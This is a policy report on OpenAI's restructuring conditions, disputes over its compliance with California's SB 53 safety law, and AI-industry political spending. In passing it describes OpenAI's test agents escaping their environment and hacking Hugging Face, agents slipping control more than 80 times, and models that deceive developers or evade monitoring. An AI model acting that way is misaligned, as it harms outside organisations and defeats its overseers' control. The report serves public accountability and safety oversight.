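In October, the attorneys general set the safety conditions in exchange for not objecting to the restructuring. The conditions meet about half of what Not For Private Gain requested in April. It called for the mission to come before every other goal, and the attorneys general secured this for decisions about safety and security but not for others, such as lobbying.

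The charter more closely matches what the campaign had asked for. Not For Private Gain had asked for the stop-and-assist commitment by name, and the August letter raised the charter again. A lawyer in Jennings's office later called it "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not put the commitment in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it is probably not legally binding on the company.

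At least one condition OpenAI agreed to, that it keep reducing risks to teenagers, seems to have had little to do with the petitions. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta had recently spoken to Altman about a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide.

### OpenAI's case that the nonprofit gained

OpenAI argues that its nonprofit can do more for the mission if it controls a company that can afford to compete. Its lawyers pointed out that Google had committed $75 billion to AI in 2025 and that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, it argues, companies with no charitable duty would develop AGI instead. The nonprofit would also get shares instead of a claim on distant profits, so it could start spending sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote that the more the company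 succeeded, the more the nonprofit's stake would be worth.

The coalition's own petition supports part of this. It said that under the old structure the nonprofit would receive no profits for years, and then no more than 2% of them for the foreseeable future. The nonprofit's spending is also set to grow. OpenAI made $7.5 million in grants in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and in March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

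That is still only about half a percent of the value of its stake in the company. Private foundations must pay out 5% a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule does not apply to it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation had a more basic objection, that OpenAI's nonprofit and company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The foundations that came out of the 1990s health deals were independent of the companies their money came from.

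OpenAI's case is weaker on control. Until 2025 the nonprofit managed the whole enterprise and could put the mission first in any decision. Now it chooses the company's directors and can veto decisions on safety. That is far more than the December 2024 plan offered, which is why Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement. But it also wrote that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit probably gained money it can spend soon, but it gave up authority in return.

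### Checking compliance a year later

In September 2026 five lawyers and campaigners from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology went through the conditions one by one. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives their ratings:

| Rating | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or not yet due | 3 |

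They found no clear breach, but could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the conditions. Much of the evidence is private, including the contract that gives the safety committee its veto, the details of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and what happens at the meetings with Bonta's office. OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report, which could have helped.

One of the three doubtful ratings concerns the rule that directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, in safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June, but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the agents crashed an internal server, the company fixed it and resumed testing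 three days later. This looks like poor judgement, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether directors considered shareholders' interests, or whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

The best evidence that the safety committee works is Kolter's testimony in Musk's trial. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain found no sign that these part-time directors had their own staff to help oversee the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. His description leaves out the nonprofit's most important power, since the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit.

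EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that had petitioned Bonta, published its own assessment in October, by then with more than 60 members. Its *OpenAI Report Card* grades the company on its duties under the law and the memorandum. On safety, it concludes that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since".

The memorandum fixes OpenAI's mission as it stands in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's April letter quotes that mission from a 2020 amendment. In the quoted passage, the nonprofit promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity but does not mention safety. The report card is about mission-statement language elsewhere, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on keeping the mission in the certificate. The report card also lists four teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. Two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness,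 closed in 2024, before the restructuring. The coalition has a stronger argument about the Preparedness team, which it says OpenAI dissolved right before the Hugging Face incident.

### Two directors out of eleven

The coalition judges that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government. Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

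OpenAI appointed Christiano seven weeks before the deadline, though the report card describes the appointment as coming "at the last minute" and looking like a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The incident may well have influenced the choice, but Not For Private Gain had been asking since November 2025 for a new director with safety expertise, which Christiano clearly has.

Whether Christiano's appointment satisfies the memorandum depends on the word "current" in California's version, which requires that within a year "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, Christiano does not count, because he joined almost eleven months later. OpenAI would have had to take an existing director off the company's board, and it did not. If "current" means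 anyone who is a director when the year ends, he counts. Delaware's version requires only two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and OpenAI has met that requirement. Both sides probably intended the looser reading, since the two states negotiated together, and EyesOnOpenAI also adopts it. But the stricter reading is at least as natural in California's text, and the report card does not mention it.

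The second half of the verdict, that OpenAI failed to meet the intent, is harder to support. The memorandum provides for directors to serve on both boards and requires them to take annual training on their separate duties. Bonta could have demanded a mostly separate board but settled for two directors who are not shared. The coalition is right that this is a weak safeguard, because the nine shared directors can outvote the other two on anything the full board decides, including whether to give up the Class N shares. But its complaint is about the deal Bonta accepted, to which it is not a party. If it wants a court to apply the stricter reading, it will have to persuade him first.

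## Accusing OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law

SB 53, California's AI safety law, requires every large developer to follow its own safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The agreement that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached with OpenAI in 2025 applies only to that company and sets no penalties. In February 2026 and again in September, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both disputes are about the meaning of a few sentences that OpenAI wrote.

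### What the law requires and who can enforce it

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (O’Melveny, 2025), a law firm's summary. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks
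- regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office, usually within 15 days
- avoid misleading statements about these risks or about whether they are following their framework

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control.

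A framework has to cover certain subjects, such as how the company tests for these risks and uses outside assessors, but the company decides what to promise. Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains that companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

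Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The Midas Project can publish an accusation and send it to his office, but he does not have to act or reply. The group would also struggle to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to let the public report critical safety incidents, but a breach of a framework is not in itself such an incident.

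Employees can tell better than outsiders whether a company is following its framework, because they can see its tests and internal decisions. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they report violations. Watchdog groups still have to work mostly from published documents, but they can now hope to interest an official who can demand the private ones.

### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

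OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". "High" is a rating in OpenAI's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which rates models by level of dangerous capability. A model with this rating could meaningfully help people cause real damage by hacking, especially if they automated it or did it on a large scale.

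The framework calls for safeguards against both misuse and misalignment of such a model. Safeguards against misuse can include giving only trusted users access to the most sensitive capabilities. Misalignment means that the model itself works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI is supposed to have the misalignment safeguards in place before it deploys the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model with hacking skills could do great harm inside the company that built it, where it may have access to valuable code and other models.

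OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards". But Gallagher pointed out in The Midas Project's newsletter that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard the framework required. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by deploying the model without the required misalignment safeguards.

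OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when a model had a high cybersecurity rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. The defence works only if OpenAI is right both about when the safeguards are required and about what the model can do.

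The Midas Project has the stronger argument about what the rule requires. The framework ties the safeguards to the cybersecurity rating, and OpenAI set out the condition about autonomy in the system card for the model it exempted. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the card to clarify what it meant.

Several critics thought the wording was clear, including Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode had co-sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI that asked about its work on the bill. None of these critics is neutral. Mowshowitz, for instance, was on the panel that recommended Encode's largest known grant. But OpenAI's admission on page 29 supports their reading, since the company would hardly have needed to explain itself if the framework had clearly contained the exception.

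OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as a policy. A model that can find security holes but loses track of its goal after an hour is less likely to carry out a long plan against its developer. But OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by writing this condition into the framework before releasing the model, since SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks if they publish the changes and their reasons. Johnston said that breaking the law would be "especially embarrassing" because it requires so little of companies.

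### Could GPT-5.3-Codex work independently for long?

Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to judge, because OpenAI has no definitive way to measure it. The company relied instead on proxy evaluations, which test related abilities. It said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

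The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also described GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks" involving research and the use of software tools. This description does not quite contradict OpenAI's defence, because the company also said users could steer the model as it worked, and a model that needs steering is not fully independent. Still, a company that promotes a model for long tasks needs good evidence to claim that the model cannot do them alone.

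OpenAI also treated uncertainty inconsistently. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex as high for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy without a definitive test for it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

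OpenAI could argue that the framework's requirements were never triggered because it had treated the model as high only out of caution. But this would be awkward after it had announced that it was activating the safeguards.

Bonta could still lose a case. A court might interpret unclear wording against OpenAI, which drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, or in OpenAI's favour because the law imposes penalties. A charge of misleading the public would be weaker still, because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

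There is no public sign that OpenAI has withdrawn its interpretation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, another model rated high for cybersecurity, has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. However, Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### A new framework with softer wording

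On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that SB 53 requires.

This change would probably make an accusation like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex harder to bring today. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" mitigations and to holding back a model if the remaining risk exceeds what the company considers acceptable, but it does not specifically require safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability. That requirement is still in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as sometimes going beyond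 what the law requires. The attorney general could point to OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe" its practices, but he would first have to persuade a court that both are binding.

The new document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes election interference and other organised attempts to distort public opinion. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI also set out tiers, numbered 1 to 3, for how dangerous a model's abilities are. At tier 3 for loss of control, for example, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade human control in ways that monitoring doesn't reliably detect.

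### Three models without risk tiers

By September OpenAI had released three major models under the new framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project found no risk tiers for them and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Forlini reported that the system cards did not mention the tiers and had no section on any of the four categories.

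The table compares the framework with what OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Category | Tiers in the framework | Published assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Preparedness Framework rating ("critical" for Astra), but no tier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three, mainly about biological and chemical threats | Preparedness Framework assessment, but no tier |
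| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | No tier, and no equivalent category in the Preparedness Framework |

The wording of OpenAI's framework is much weaker than Forlini's article suggested. The article described the framework as a promise to assign every new model a tier in all four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. But OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may be a better way to handle that risk. Its tables for the other categories describe abilities and give examples, but do not list mitigations.

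OpenAI made firmer commitments to test models before deployment for signs that they have reached a new tier, and to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. However, it could do both without telling the public which tier a model had reached. It promised to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but did not specifically promise to publish the tier. It also wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The wording therefore favours OpenAI on the narrow question of whether it had to include tiers in the system cards.

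The Midas Project has a stronger argument about loss of control. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment with each new model, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control. OpenAI therefore has to summarise its assessment of that danger publicly, regardless of the commitments or tiers in its framework. When Fortune asked about the accusation, the company pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks, not to a separate report. If none of its publications contains the summary, OpenAI has probably broken the law.

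For cyberattacks and biological weapons, readers can mostly infer the omitted tiers, because the framework's descriptions of tiers 2 and 3 closely match the Preparedness Framework's high and critical levels. Astra's critical rating for cybersecurity, for example, implies that it belongs in tier 3. Readers cannot do this for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework rates a model's ability to improve AI systems, which is one possible source of that risk, but not its ability to deceive its developers or evade their monitoring. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra reported that the model handled requests for help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than its predecessor, but such tests measure how it responds to a dangerous user rather than the risk of losing control of it.

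OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the new framework explained how its practices aligned with specific legal requirements. This response largely repeated OpenAI's May announcement and did not explain the missing tiers. It was also weak because it presented the new document as an explanation of other policies, although OpenAI had named that document as its framework under California law. OpenAI could have made a better case by citing the qualifications in its own text, including the warning that most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".

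A company that relies on such qualifications may avoid a penalty, but the state then has little to enforce. SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague, since a precise rule is easier to break than a promise to do whatever is appropriate. According to the Carnegie report, one of the choices California still has to make is how detailed frameworks should be. The penalties alone are unlikely to persuade OpenAI to be more specific, because the maximum for the three models would be only $12 million even if the state counted every missing tier in all four categories as a separate violation.

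### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

Three weeks before the September accusation, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had not triggered any duty under the law. SB 53's reporting rules mainly cover incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and companies must publish reports when they deploy a model, not while they are testing it. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, and Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill of his in 2024. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that Wiener called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

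On 21 August OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

This was a considerable change of position. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) had written to Newsom asking him to harmonise California's rules with international standards, including the EU's code of practice, and to avoid duplicate requirements. It had lobbied against SB 53 and supported it only after Newsom signed it. Calvin welcomed the new request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. But he called OpenAI's statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny".

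OpenAI may also gain from stricter rules. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the rules would be harder for smaller developers to afford and could become a "moat" around OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter while arguing for fewer state requirements. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

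The proposal would fill a real but narrow gap. OpenAI's wording would not require developers to watch for a model that damaged only its developer's own systems. The proposal also would not address the disputes with The Midas Project, which arose because OpenAI's frameworks were unclear and, as Gallagher noted in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model's release. The California legislature had a few days left in its session when OpenAI made its request. In November the Carnegie report still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

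### What the attorneys general have done

When Fortune asked about the GPT-5.3-Codex accusation in February, Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. His office has since become much more active, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. It opened a formal investigation of the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

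In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the same incident, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June over a different matter, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint centres on how OpenAI tests its models. Bonta alleges that the company knew they were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its precautions. He wants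 the court to impose penalties and order OpenAI to stop the risky testing.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

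There is no public evidence that The Midas Project prompted the lawsuit, and Bonta does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over either of the group's accusations. But part of his argument resembles the group's method, because he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring people that it had suitable safeguards. He can also demand evidence that a watchdog group cannot get. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

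The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far below the maximum under SB 53, though courts can count many violations in one case. The law also covers misleading statements about any part of a company's business. If the court agrees that OpenAI misled the public by departing from its own safety policies, Bonta could make the same argument about the Preparedness Framework, even if SB 53 no longer makes that document binding.

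## Investigating the industry's political spending

By 2026 The Midas Project was investigating political campaigns against AI regulation as well as companies' safety promises. The campaigns are harder to investigate from public documents, because companies publish their safety frameworks but people who pay for anonymous political messages usually hide their involvement. Investigators have to infer it from website code, client lists and social media activity. The group's political investigations focused mainly on Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and a nonprofit that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes those who want stricter rules.

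### Leading the Future and its money

*OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the August 2025 launch as a $100 million push against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers who support them. The main backers were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

By June 2026, Brockman and his wife had paid $25 million of their $50 million pledge. The Tech Oversight Project said this was about a third of the $75 million the super PAC had raised. Johnston had called it a $125 million super PAC in April, but that figure probably included pledges.

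Leading the Future, as a super PAC, must name its donors, but its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, generally does not have to. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had given $10 million to each of two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of federal records. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours AI safety rules, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York candidate who had written a state AI bill. That is more than twice the total of White's figures for the race, which probably date from earlier. Bores lost in June, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent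 only $7.4 million on general election races.

### Model Republic and the identical posts

The Midas Project publishes its political investigations in the newsletter Model Republic. In an early one, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found that more than a dozen conservative influencers had written suspiciously similar posts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

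The posts were public, so anyone could check how similar they were. The claim that Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers, had organised them was a guess. Several of the accounts had documented or apparent ties to the firm's earlier campaigns, and Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* called the guess reasonable. But an influencer's past work for a firm does not show that the firm paid for a particular post, and influencers also copy each other without being paid.

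### Anonymous accounts that attacked AI critics

In April 2026 Johnston wrote that an anonymous X account had begun targeting him personally and was using AI-generated posts to make opposition to OpenAI's critics look like a grassroots movement. He attributed the account to the political operation around the super PAC Leading the Future, and had found links to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC. He also reported that Leading the Future's websites shared many legal and technical features with those of the firm's other clients. The similarities are good evidence that the firm worked for the super PAC, but they do not show who ran the account.

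In June he and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two more accounts, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, a John Doomer post showed an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for attacks on Altman. Other posts look more like parody, such as one boasting about mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' ventilation.

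The accusation depends on four claims, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **What the accounts posted.** This is documented, since Lorenz and Johnston quoted and described individual posts.
- **Who spread the posts.** Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* names Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI. Shares on X are public and can be checked, but people often share posts by accounts they do not control.
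- **Who ran the accounts.** The Tech Oversight Project describes them as tied to people connected to the super PAC. Neither it nor Obsolete sets out the evidence for that tie.
- **Who paid.** The Tech Oversight Project's headline states that Leading the Future funded the accounts, but the item below it cites no payment.

If the Tech Oversight Project is right about who shared the posts, the claim that senior people in the network spread them is well supported. The charge that the super PAC paid somebody to impersonate a violent activist is much more serious, but it is an inference. Neither publication includes a reply from Leading the Future about these accounts.

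Johnston also documented pornographic bot accounts boosting posts from groups that Leading the Future backed. This is even weaker evidence, because anyone can use bots to boost someone else's posts.

### The news site without reporters

Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, published in late April, gives much fuller evidence. His investigation began when Nathan Calvin of Encode forwarded him an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted written answers for a story on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen said he worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that named no editors or reporters and had published 94 articles in under four months.

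Johnston ran the articles through an AI detector, which classified only three as written by a person. Detectors make mistakes, but he also had the site's code, which any visitor's browser downloads. The code contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". The site also exposed its editing records. An article typically went out ten seconds after someone resolved the last problem flagged by the automated reviewer. In 42 cases, the reviewer's overall verdict was still that the article needed revision.

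He then tried to work out who was behind the site.

| Claim | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote nearly all the articles | Website code, editing records, AI detector | Mostly documents |
| "Michael Chen" was software | Code for a "reporter agent"; no trace of Chen elsewhere | Strong inference |
| Novus Public Affairs, a Republican PR firm, ran the site | Its president promoted the site and appeared in it as a source; articles matched clients' interests | Inference |
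| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's published client list | Document |
| Targeted Victory was close to Leading the Future | Its chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Public fact |
| Leading the Future used the site | The links above; shared talking points | Inference, later partly confirmed |

The claim about Novus has the weakest support. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Acutus also attacked pharmacy benefit managers, which manage prescription drug insurance, while the drug industry's trade association, a Novus client, was lobbying for a law against them. This evidence is consistent with Novus running the site, but also with Novus paying to use a site that somebody else ran.

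Only about 15% of the articles, or roughly fourteen, were about AI. Others favoured cryptocurrency, natural gas or Republican candidates for the Senate. The site therefore looks more like a service for many clients than an AI industry project. Johnston qualified his claim in the text with "If I'm right", but his headline said that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding it". Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the evidence striking but "not a smoking gun".

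Leading the Future's reply, quoted in Obsolete, provided better evidence than the article had. The super PAC said it did not use Acutus and had not known about it, but that a vendor apparently had used the site and had since been dropped. The statement confirms a link between Acutus and a contractor for the super PAC, but it does not name the contractor or establish that the super PAC ordered any articles. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found in August that Acutus had published nothing since the story broke.

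One reader thought Johnston had exposed something deceptive but "largely inconsequential", and the site had been linked four times on X, which suggests that few people were reading it. However, its operators used the site's files to invite AI companies' crawlers to collect its articles, so they may have hoped to reach people through chatbots' answers.

Johnston was also investigating people he believed had attacked him, and he had served on the board of PauseAI, another target of the site. These connections could have biased him, but he described the code and records in enough detail for others to examine them.

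### How closely OpenAI is tied to the super PAC

In May an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had given any support to the super PAC Leading the Future or to Build American AI. In June OpenAI said it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations.

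No public record contradicts OpenAI on corporate donations, but its claim to be separate is less convincing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, joined the early conversations with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. WIRED reported that Lehane helped set up Leading the Future, though he said he was not involved in its daily decisions. Brockman told the magazine that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Obsolete reports that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist at Transformer, a claim OpenAI denied.

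Johnston's phrase "OpenAI's super PAC" is therefore wrong if it means that the company owns or finances Leading the Future, but it fairly describes how some people in Washington see the group. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional offices routinely attribute the group's wishes to OpenAI.

Other reporters have examined the same operation. After a marketing agency working for Build American AI approached her, Lorenz reported in WIRED that it was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that Targeted Victory had set up a nonprofit that appeared to channel money back to the firm.

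### Complaints to the authorities

According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this violated the Federal Election Commission's disclosure rules. It is the only accusation of an election-law breach to attract much notice. A super PAC has to report whom it pays, but if it pays a new company that then hires others, voters may learn only the new company's name. The allegation became public five days before the election, and there is no sign of a ruling.

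There is also no public sign that The Midas Project took its findings on Acutus or the anonymous accounts to the commission or the tax authorities. It may have had little to gain from doing so. Federal election rules mostly cover spending on candidates, so an anonymous post attacking an activist probably breaks none of them. The commission also needs four votes from its six seats to open an investigation, and its cases often continue past the election.

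Campaigners used the findings to put pressure on politicians instead. In April, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups had already urged Democrats to disavow the super PAC's endorsements, as the project announced in *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*. The organisers of a ChatGPT boycott later got more than 50 groups to back a pledge to refuse the super PAC's money. Their website, QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, lists the John Doomer account and Acutus among the tactics that watchdogs and journalists had "allegedly" caught the super PAC using.

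### Brockman's retreat

Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a June Slack message that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times reported the message on 30 September, according to Yildirim. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, also treated the message as the end of the pledge, though the wording leaves Brockman free to give more later.

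He explained that Leading the Future kept affecting how people saw the company and had become a distraction for its employees. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) argues that pressure from staff made him back down. WIRED reported in July that employees had donated more than $200,000 to a super PAC meant to counter Leading the Future. About a hundred Democratic campaign workers also asked their party to reject Leading the Future's money, but their letter came in September, too late to explain what Brockman wrote in June.

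The watchdogs' contribution is plausible but unproven. The Acutus story, which could have embarrassed OpenAI's staff, appeared about a month before June. Obsolete argues that AI researchers have a lot of leverage over their employers because they are scarce, which fits a reader's 2024 advice to Johnston to concentrate on employees. But neither Yildirim's account of the backlash nor the part of Brockman's message that she quotes mentions The Midas Project. The super PAC was also becoming unpopular for other reasons, including its opposition to limits on data centres and its campaign against Bores.

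The decision did not leave Leading the Future short of money. It reported $34 million in cash across its network shortly before the election.

### Spending by AI safety groups

Supporters of the industry reply that its critics do the same. In late 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, alleged that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning the public against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). A total that large presumably includes spending on research and advocacy as well as elections.

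There is firmer evidence about Public First Action, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety and is tied to three super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million in 2026, according to Axios. One of those super PACs, Public First, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. As a company, Anthropic has therefore given far more to political groups than OpenAI says it has. Anthropic's gift is public, but Public First Action, like Build American AI, can generally keep other donors' names private.

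Some groups critical of AI also face accusations of disguising who they are. Humans First presents itself as a conservative grassroots movement, but the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cited NBC News reporting that key figures in the group came from left-wing activism.

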